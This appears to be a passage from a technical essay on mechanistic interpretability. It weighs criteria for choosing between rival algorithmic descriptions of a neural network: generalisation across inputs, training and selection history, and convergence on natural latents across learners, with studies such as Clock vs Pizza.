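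They compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Prices, familiar format | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
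| Probe at end of prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar price questions, but it did little better than guessing once the currency changed. The performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. It had the best score in eight of the ten altered settings, though confidence scored higher on a longer version of the instruction task (0.931 versus 0.860). Counterfactual simulation also had no advantage on exam questions in their usual form. These questions range from law to algebra and share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm describes only a small part of how the model answers them.

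When two candidate locations for a variable have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts better. Variables with higher IIA usually predicted better, but some in early layers had high IIA and predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

This is good evidence for using prediction to decide where a variable is, but weaker evidence for using it to choose between algorithms, because each task had only one algorithm. The method also needs the model's activations on every new question, so it can detect that the algorithm has stopped working on an input but can't predict this from the description alone.

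### Prediction without use

A feature can predict what a network will do on new inputs even if the network doesn't rely on that feature. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

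All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. On the new kind, most fell into distinct groups that followed one rule or the other. Some networks had attention heads that picked out the places where the nesting went wrong. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new kind.

The researchers then removed these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one common type of head became better at applying the nesting rule. Those heads were a sign that the network had learned the rule, but they interfered with applying it. Li and colleagues are willing to use them for prediction, but it would be wrong to describe them as the part that checks nesting. Sutter and colleagues' parasite features were also spurious and also carried over to new vocabulary.

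Interventions on familiar inputs don't solve this problem. Removing the attention patterns reduced the networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly with the effect on new strings (0.24). If we want a description to hold over a range of inputs, we should intervene across that range.

### Different circuits that work alike

Sometimes the description changes with the inputs even though the network's procedure stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must then produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They searched for a circuit three times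 for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their edges, depending on the model. Repeated searches within one band gave circuits that overlapped by only one to three percentage points more, so the differences between bands are weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. These extra edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as they did on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with the common edges alone. Activations could also be swapped between bands in these models, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at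 least 0.94.

The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. They first disabled parts of six networks and confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Transfer between bands wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The paper attributes this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer, but without a consistent advantage for rare-word circuits.

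The stability criterion often fails to separate one list of edges from the others, because many lists transfer about equally well. It works better for algorithms. One procedure, which finds the earlier occurrence of the words and copies what came next, covers all the bands, and most of the heads that carry it out belong to the shared core.

### Who chooses the range?

We can often make a description score worse by changing the test inputs. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a version of this for simplified explanations that match a model on ordinary data but contain hidden errors. Suppose an explanation is wrong about a rare kind of input that makes up 1% of the data. It will fail at least half the time on a test set where half the inputs are of that kind. In trained networks, changing the test can even change the ranking of subcircuits.

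However, the theorem applies only if the explanation is wrong on some input. M matches N on all sixteen inputs, so reweighting them cannot lower its accuracy. We also do not always have to choose a range of inputs before comparing two descriptions. M fits every input that the faces-only rule fits, and eight more, so it never does worse and usually does better. We need a reason to favour one range only when each description fits some inputs that the other does not. The network itself does not provide that reason, though the inputs it will receive in use may.

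### Networks that switch procedures

A criterion that rewards a single description for covering every input may also be too demanding, because such a description may not exist. Some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks classified familiar strings correctly but judged unfamiliar ones by their first bracket alone, so neither procedure describes those networks on all inputs. Other networks run two algorithms in parallel.

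We can reply by including the switch in the description. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They could find each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by the end. In between, algorithms that first add two of the numbers fitted only partly. They therefore combined several algorithms, with a rule for which one applies to each input. Some inputs get an algorithm with no intermediate steps, which fits easily because it specifies so little about the computation. They found that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls as the combination explains more inputs.

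We risk sorting the inputs to fit results we have already seen. In the extreme case, every input gets its own procedure, and the description is just a table of answers. To justify describing a network as switching between two procedures, the proposed switch should also sort new inputs correctly, and the circuit for each procedure should fail on inputs assigned to the other, as happened in the networks with two cues.

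### Describing the task instead of the network

A description may hold across many inputs because it fits the task rather than the network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of transformers matched the originals well on familiar data and less well on new data. Some simplified versions generalised better than the originals, so anyone judging them by task accuracy would have preferred them in the cases where they described the network wrongly.

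The remedy is to compare a description with the network's actual outputs, including its errors. M itself fails this test if the objects can be any numbers. When both pairs differ, N's answer is yes only if |p − q| is at most 0.99(p + q), so neither difference can be more than 199 times the other. With shapes 0 and 200 and faces 0 and 1, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so N's answer is no. M wrongly predicts that N's answer will be yes, although yes is the correct answer to the question.

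A more accurate description is that N compares the sizes of the two differences and treats them as alike unless one is more than 199 times the other. For whole numbers from 0 to 199, this description and M always give the same answer, and M is simpler. For larger numbers, or when there are small errors in recording the objects (for example, shapes 0 and 0.001 with faces 0 and 1), only the ratio description predicts what N will do.

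## Choosing by how the network was trained

Two descriptions of a device can agree about all its physical states and still differ about which function it computes. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) discusses an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

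A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means "true". If high voltage means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes OR. More careful measurement can't settle which function it computes, because both descriptions fit every voltage. Some philosophers therefore appeal to the gate's history, either what someone built it to do or which of its effects explain why it is still there. For a neural network, that would mean choosing the description that fits its training history.

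### Grouping states and labelling them

The AND and OR readings divide the voltages into the same two groups and differ only in which group means "true". *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, separates this problem from uncertainty about the groups themselves. It describes a gate with three voltage ranges, which we can combine into two groups in more than one way. Below, T stands for true and F for false.

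| Inputs, in either order (volts) | Output (volts) | If only 7–10 is true | If 4–10 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 and 0–3 | 0–3 | F, F → F | F, F → F |
| 0–3 and 4–6 | 4–6 | F, F → F | F, T → T |
| 0–3 and 7–10 | 7–10 | F, T → T | F, T → T |
| 4–6 and 4–6 | 4–6 | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 4–6 and 7–10 | 7–10 | F, T → T | T, T → T |
| 7–10 and 7–10 | 4–6 | T, T → F | T, T → T |

The first grouping gives XOR and the second gives OR. Swapping "true" and "false" turns OR into AND, but no swap of labels turns XOR into OR.

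The rival descriptions of the hand-built network N can differ in both ways. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout M changes only the labels. M and M* differ in something closer to grouping: which aspects of the network's state belong together as one variable. M treats N's first two hidden units, a and b, as a single part, while the rotated version of M* splits the same layer into the difference a − b and everything else. A historical criterion has to choose between descriptions that differ in this second way.

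Fresco and colleagues see nothing wrong with indeterminacy about which computation a system performs, and speculate that brains benefit from it by using one structure for several tasks. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, David Chalmers also accepts that some systems perform more than one computation. Philosophers who want a single answer have proposed that it depends on what the system's states represent, what the scientist wants to explain, or what the system is for.

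### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. According to the *selected effects* theory, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it, so the heart's function is to pump blood. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan with reaching this view independently in the 1980s. Nicholas Shea's 2018 version also covers behaviour that an animal learns from feedback.

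The theory's main attraction is that it explains how a part can fail. If a part's function were whatever it does now, the part could never malfunction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the same point about representation. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire in response to edges. If evolution selected them for detecting edges, it is an error when one fires without an edge, but the correlation alone would not make it an error.

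Training history would help us describe the imagined network that runs M with a single exception. If training preserved the comparison because it distinguished matching objects from different ones, we have a reason to keep M as the description and call the exception a mistake.

Defenders of a *teleofunctional* account of computation use functions of this kind to choose between groupings. They imagine a species of plankton with two light sensors. It drifts when both sensors are dark, swims upward when both detect bright light, and swims sideways otherwise. If we count dim light as dark and swimming sideways as drifting, the plankton computes AND, since it swims upward only when both sensors detect bright light. If we count dim light as bright and swimming sideways as swimming upward, it computes OR, since it swims when either sensor detects any light.

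On this account, the plankton computes AND if its ancestors survived because rising towards bright light brought them to food near the surface. It computes OR if they survived because moving away in any light separated them from competitors. If both effects mattered, it computes both.

On this account, the wider environment matters only when the system's own organisation doesn't settle which computation it performs. If another part of the plankton responds only to the signal for upward movement, that response already favours AND. Neural networks have many such parts, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. That may be why interventions on a finished network can settle so much without information about its training history. Interpretability researchers mostly work this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that they describe a component's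 role by what activates it, what happens afterwards, or both.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Networks usually learn by *gradient descent*. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps.

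Training doesn't look much like natural selection, because there is one network instead of a population, and nothing produces random variants and discards the worse ones. But selection doesn't require reproduction. Garson defines a part's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention within a biological population". The members of a population must also affect one another's chances of survival. Hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, but this isn't selection, because no rock's survival depends on the others.

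Garson finds selection of this kind in the brain. In normal cats, about 80% of cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months, most cells came to respond only to the other eye. But kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly the normal pattern. So the covered eye's connections weaken because they lose a competition with the open eye's connections, not merely because they go unused. Garson contrasts this with *construction*, in which use strengthens a connection without weakening any other.

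Gradient descent can resemble either process, as a small model shows. Suppose the correct output is always 1, and a network can reach it by two routes. Each route passes through two weights, both equal to u on the first route and to v on the second. The first route contributes 2u² to the output and the second contributes v², which leaves an error of

e = 1 − 2u² − v².

Many training methods also use *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks every weight at some rate λ. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the weights grow at these proportional rates:

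u grows at 2e − λ, and v grows at e − λ.

Without weight decay, both routes grow until the error is gone, and then both remain. This is close to construction. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the first route stops growing when the error falls to 0.05. At that error, the second route shrinks at a rate of 0.05 and eventually disappears, because the more effective route has reduced the error below the level that would sustain it. The routes compete for error as a limited resource, much as neurons compete for a chemical that keeps them alive.

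So it seems reasonable to speak of selection among the parts of a network, at least when they compete in this way. We would have to drop Garson's restriction to biological populations and find evidence of competition in each case. Shea's version requires less, because learning from feedback can create functions without competition between parts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is similarly permissive, holding that trained weights encode the functions that the model "was selected to perform".

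A part might also inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it. In Millikan's example, a chameleon's skin pattern has the function of concealment even though no chameleon has had that pattern before, because the mechanism that made it has that function. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected effects theory needs functions of this kind. The parts of a network could inherit theirs from the training program, which people wrote for a purpose. Garson objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a part inherits its function from. A unit in a chatbot might inherit the function of predicting text, helping users or earning money for the developer, and we could not determine from any of these which algorithm the unit belongs to.

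### Does training reward the inner steps?

The loss depends only on outputs, and M and M* give the same outputs, so training may seem unable to favour either.

However, gradient descent also changes the inner weights, in proportion to their influence on the output. Suppose training had produced N's weights. The later layers use only the sum a + b, so a slight change in the difference a − b that left the sum alone would not affect the loss, and training would not select for or against it. The difference is a by-product of how the network computes the sum, like the heart's thumping. On this view, M's variable B1 has a function, but the variable D1 in the rotated version of M* does not.

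That is a reason to prefer M, but it adds little to the reason we already had, which we could check without knowing how the weights were produced.

Language models show more clearly what we can and can't determine from a network's history of rewards. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares two stages of training. In the first, *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers determine the reward.

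Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and still wrote that it was Warsaw. A model that had only been pre-trained would succeed at its task by answering "Warsaw", since that would be the likely next word. The same answer would be a mistake for a model whose training rewarded true answers. Even if the two models had the same weights, the difference in their training would affect whether the answer was a mistake.

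Knowing the task doesn't tell us how either model reaches "Warsaw". The model might use information about which cities are capitals, or only about which names tend to occur together in text. To find out, the paper proposes adjusting a layer's activations to match one of these patterns more closely, then the other, and checking which change improves the model's performance more. Australia would make a good test if its name appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The training history determines what counts as an improvement, but we need the intervention to choose between the two descriptions.

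### What exactly did training select?

Even when selection has clearly taken place, it can be hard to say what it favoured. Frogs snap at small dark flying objects, and in their natural surroundings most of these are flies. Shea argues that the habit persisted because it caught food, and that catching small dark objects was incidental, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake.

Choosing by how the network was trained works when one property explains the rewards and the other only accompanies it, but not when two procedures would have earned exactly the same rewards. In the bracket experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, no reward favoured the nesting rule over the counting rule, yet the networks did not all learn the same one.

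The networks' weights changed in different ways during training, so we could compare those changes as well as the rewards. But to recognise a nesting rule forming in the weights, we need to know what one looks like there, which requires the same alignment maps and interventions as before.

A description chosen by selection history also leaves out effects that training did not reward, some of which are important. If a copy of N had learned its weights from examples containing only 0s and 1s, it would still give N's wrong answers for some larger numbers. On the historical view these are malfunctions, because training selected the network for distinguishing matches from mismatches. But predicting them requires the ratio description instead of M. Garson accepts more than one concept of function in biology, and a defender of the historical view can do the same here. They could use the trained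 function to identify the network's errors and its present causal structure to determine what it does.

### Two networks with the same weights

So far, we have used a network's training history in two ways that are easy to confuse. The history might make a description true, so that a network with a different history would run a different algorithm. Or it might only help us find a description that is true for other reasons, as a doctor asks when a pain began to help identify the disease, without thinking the date is part of it.

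If training history makes a description true, two networks with identical weights can run different algorithms. Suppose N got its weights from training and a second network got the same weights from a random number generator. The two networks give the same output on every input and respond the same way to every intervention. But if the description M is true of N because of what training selected, it isn't true of the second network.

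Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is the best-known case of this kind. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy walks and talks as he did, but nothing ever selected its parts for anything, so on a strict historical theory it has no functions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers such a creature and calls it "an arguably bad result" to conclude that its states have no content.

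N is a less extreme case because it is hand-built and its builders had a purpose. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a similar chain for language models: gradient descent optimised the model, a human optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the human. However, the post treats this chain as unnecessary to a theory of meaning. A criterion based on purpose can apply to hand-built networks, but not to the one from the random number generator.

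Defenders of the teleofunctional account accept that two physically identical plankton can compute different functions if selection shaped a part in only one of them. On their view, a copied part can acquire a function later if it goes on to help its owner survive. They also accept that if some plankton moved to a place where nothing else in their bodies relied on the AND signal, their visual system would stop computing AND, even though its structure had not changed.

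This seems a serious drawback if we want to know how a network works. Any prediction or repair that works for one of the identical networks also works for the other. Their training histories may matter to whether we call an output a mistake, and some philosophers think a system's history matters to whether it has a mind, but neither is a reason to describe the two mechanisms differently.

### Training as evidence

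This problem doesn't affect the more modest claim that training history helps us find the right description. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra argued that studying only finished networks is like studying animals while ignoring evolution. A feature may be left over from an earlier stage of training, and a researcher who sees only the final network may assign it a role it no longer has.

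Omkar Ranadive and colleagues found a likely example in the same year. Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, which makes them look important. In the networks they studied, these neurons appeared within the first few passes through the training data and then became much less common. Suppressing them early damaged training, but suppressing them later had little effect on accuracy. This is good evidence against a description of the finished network that relies heavily on such neurons. It is also evidence against assuming that a part still does what it first did, since these neurons helped at first.

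In the best-known work on algorithms that emerge late in training, also from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network memorised its training examples quickly, but began to answer new ones correctly only much later. The final network represents numbers as angles and combines them using trigonometric identities. The researchers traced this mechanism back through training and found that it had grown gradually before the accuracy on new examples jumped. The jump came as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

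For part of training, then, the network contained both a table of answers and a general method, so a description that mentioned only one would have been incomplete. This resembles the competition in our two-route model. But the researchers could follow the growth of the trigonometric method only after they had identified it in the finished network, using interventions and analysis of the weights. The training history supports the description they had already identified and explains how the network came to fit it.

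A network's training history is more useful for choosing a description if we can predict what training will produce. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) do this for the alignment of concepts with directions in a network's activations. Simpler maps can begin to fit as a network learns its task. A theory of how training creates linear directions could give a reason to use linear maps that doesn't depend on experiments with linear maps.

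Yang and colleagues consider objects that are square or circular and red or blue. They take the average activations for red squares and subtract those for red circles, then do the same for the blue objects. Their *abstraction score*, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. It is 1 when shape has the same direction for both colours, 0 when the two directions are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

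We can calculate this score for the shape comparison in N, using matching and differing faces in place of the two colours. The score is 1 in the first hidden layer, where the comparison doesn't depend on the faces, and 0.5 in the second. At the output it is −1, because changing the shapes from matching to differing raises Y when the faces match and lowers it when they differ. A single direction for B1 is therefore easy to justify early in N but impossible to justify at the output.

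For a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities, the researchers derive the score that training eventually reaches:

α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) ÷ (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ describes the inputs and ν₂ describes the correct outputs. Each measures how strongly the data separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, relative to how strongly they separate squares from circles. If ν₁ is 1 and ν₂ is 1/4, the final score is 1/3. If the correct outputs don't depend on the combination of color and shape, ν₂ is 0 and the final score is 1, whatever the inputs are.

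In this model, the size of the starting weights affects how the score changes during training but not its final value. When ν₁ν₂ is below 1 and the score starts below its final value, it rises past that value and then falls back. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1, and the score can stay near 1 for so long that training ends before it falls. A researcher could therefore find an almost perfect linear direction in one network and a much weaker one in another trained on the same data.

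The exact solution depends on strong assumptions, including a highly symmetrical dataset and a final layer that is always optimal for the current activations. Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes still matched its predictions in several respects. Larger starting weights lowered the peak, and deeper networks had higher final scores.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU and some similar functions never strengthen positive alignment and generally weaken it. To test this in the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the nonlinearity from one block and measured the activations just after it. Alignment improved for all 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish. A classifier also did at least as well on new examples for 17 of the 18 pairs, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This suggests looking for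 linear variables in the sums that units compute before the nonlinearity.

A consistent direction still doesn't show that training selected the concept. In the researchers' analysis, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the correct outputs in ReLU networks than in linear networks. A direction for shape may therefore be consistent largely because the images already separated shapes consistently, whether or not that helped the network answer correctly.

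## Choosing the description that different learners would share

If a network has a consistent direction for shape because its training images already separated shapes consistently, other networks trained on similar images should find a similar direction. We could therefore also break a tie between two descriptions by preferring the one whose variables other learners would use too.

The best argument for this criterion is that a description shared by different learners is less likely to be arbitrary. A variable may appear in a description only because one network started from particular weights, or because one researcher likes to think in those terms. Learners with different designs and starting points don't share these accidents, so if they arrive at the same variables, the cause is probably something they do share, such as the world they are learning about. If any efficient learner would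 find the same limited set of summaries of the world, a description in those terms is not an artefact of one observer. The philosopher David Lewis similarly held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of who describes them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts:

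- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains the information that matters far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: people use these summaries as the concepts of everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical. The criterion depends mainly on the third. The second would also help, because people could then understand the shared description.

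One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", since small summaries can be useful even if there is more than one good set of them. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, relative to the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to maps, could navigate the same sea but struggled to work out what this island was for.

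Wentworth replied that different minds may use different abstractions. People on an island near the equator, for example, may never need the concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. This is a weaker claim than uniqueness. It would rule out slightly distorted versions of a natural variable, but it doesn't determine which natural variables a particular network uses.

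### Two conditions for a natural latent

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when convergence between two learners is guaranteed. The learners make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different *latent variables*, which they infer instead of observing. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

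1. *Mediation*: Λ screens the parts off from each other. Once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. *Redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give us almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

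The main theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof for two parts, X₁ and X₂, is short. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

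Two natural latents over the same parts both satisfy the two conditions, so each determines the other. They carry the same information, although they may label it differently.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short. The mediation error is the number of bits that the parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remain when we know only one part. For two parts, the theorem becomes

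uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, unless the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

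The theorem also explains why another learner's variables must contain the natural latent, even when that learner uses a more complicated model. Suppose Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the two parts, X₁ and X₂, have in common. Bob's variable then determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is natural. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since either one trivially screens off the two parts from each other, so the guarantee requires Alice's variable to be recoverable from each.

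This assumes that the learners agree in their predictions about the two parts, use latent variables that explain all the dependence between those parts, and divide the system into the same parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist.

### Natural latents in N

We can apply the two conditions to the hand-built network N by treating its activations as the system. Suppose all the objects are 0s and 1s and every input is equally likely. The first two hidden units, a and b, are both 0 when the shapes match, and exactly one of them is 1 otherwise. A unit in the second layer copies their sum, p.

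If a and b are the two parts, "the shapes match" is not a natural latent over them, because neither unit alone determines it. When a is 1, the shapes differ, but when a is 0, they might match or differ, and the same is true of b. Knowing one unit leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about this one-bit variable. Mediation also fails, because once we know that the shapes differ, we can work out either unit from the other. No exact natural latent exists for this division. The units can be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), and any variable that we could read from either unit alone would have the same value in all three cases. A constant cannot explain why the two units are never both 1.

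If we treat a and b together as one part and p as the other, we can tell from either part alone whether the shapes match. Once we know whether they match, p has only one possible value, so a and b give no further information about it. "The shapes match" now meets both conditions exactly.

Other divisions of N give other results.

| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | none |
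| a and b | p | whether the shapes match |
| first hidden layer | second hidden layer | both comparisons together |
| second hidden layer | output Y | the final answer |

The last three rows follow a pattern. When a network computes part B entirely from part A, the state of B is always a natural latent between them. Both A and B determine that state, and once we know it, there is nothing left to learn about B. In a deterministic network, we can therefore make almost any unit's value a natural latent by dividing the network between that unit and the units that feed it. Which latents we find thus depends mostly on how we choose the division, and the theorem assumes that learners already agree on one.

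The natural latent also depends on the range of inputs. If the objects are numbers from 0 to 9, the natural latent between the pair and p is the size of the difference between the shapes, because the pair and p remain dependent when we know only that the shapes differ. This fits the more accurate description of N, in which N compares the sizes of two differences, better than it fits M.

M* also passes the test. Geiger and colleagues showed that its variables D1 and D2 are a one-to-one recoding of B1 and B2, so if one pair is natural between the two hidden layers, the other is too. The theorem guarantees agreement only up to such recodings, and the choice between M and M* depends on which recoding we use.

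### Do networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect real learners to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent contains the least information that still accounts for what the parts share, so storing it would benefit a system with limited capacity. It is also available from each part, so tracking it would help a system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs. They present this as an intuition, and it needs evidence.

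The best-known evidence comes from work on the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis by proposing that images, text and brain activity are all projections of one reality, and that better models come closer to representing its structure. To test the hypothesis, researchers give one model a set of pictures and another the matching captions, then check whether pictures that lie close together in the first model have captions that lie close together in the second.

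Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. First, larger models represent each item with more numbers, and on some measures even unrelated representations look similar when there are many numbers per item and few test items. Second, larger models tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

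To correct for both effects, they shuffled which caption went with which picture many times and recalculated the best match after each shuffle. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text.

The results depended on how similarity was measured. One common measure, *centered kernel alignment*, compares the pattern of similarities across all the items at once. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure is the proportion of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the models matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues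 therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other.

The weaker hypothesis may give up too much. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ both in what they compare and in whether they are local or global. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order such criteria by strictness and argue that the loss of global convergence can come from correcting a maximum over layers, which leaves the question open. They also report that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet across runs.

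Some convergence between models' representations seems well established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to. Most of these models learn from photographs and text made by people, and many have similar designs. They may be converging on the statistics of human records, in which case a learner with other senses or at another physical scale could settle on different variables.

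*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that representations could align because they contain the same spurious correlations, and that alignment alone doesn't show what a representation is about. The paper suggests studying how a representation functions in the system that uses it, which would again involve interventions.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A stricter test of the criterion is to train many networks on one small task and see whether they learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Clock and the Pizza* for addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks added numbers from 0 to 58 and gave the remainder after division by 59.

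In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the learned representations placed the numbers around circles. The researchers identified two ways of using such a circle. A twelve-hour clock face illustrates both, with 12 at 0 degrees and each hour adding 30 degrees.

The *Clock* algorithm adds angles. 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, so their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. Neel Nanda's team had found this trigonometric method, which requires the network to multiply quantities from the two inputs.

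The *Pizza* algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint, like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 therefore have the same midpoint but different answers.

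This weakness shows up in the network's outputs. If w sets the spacing of the numbers around a circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Only the Pizza score depends on the distance between a and b, the two numbers to be added. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. This network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. The network was running several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, so some could compensate for the others' errors.

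Small changes in setup determined which algorithm the networks learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the *attention rate*, which runs from 0, where the network gives every position equal weight, to 1, where it uses its learned weights. Networks learned Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn Clock. Some networks may have combined the two, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

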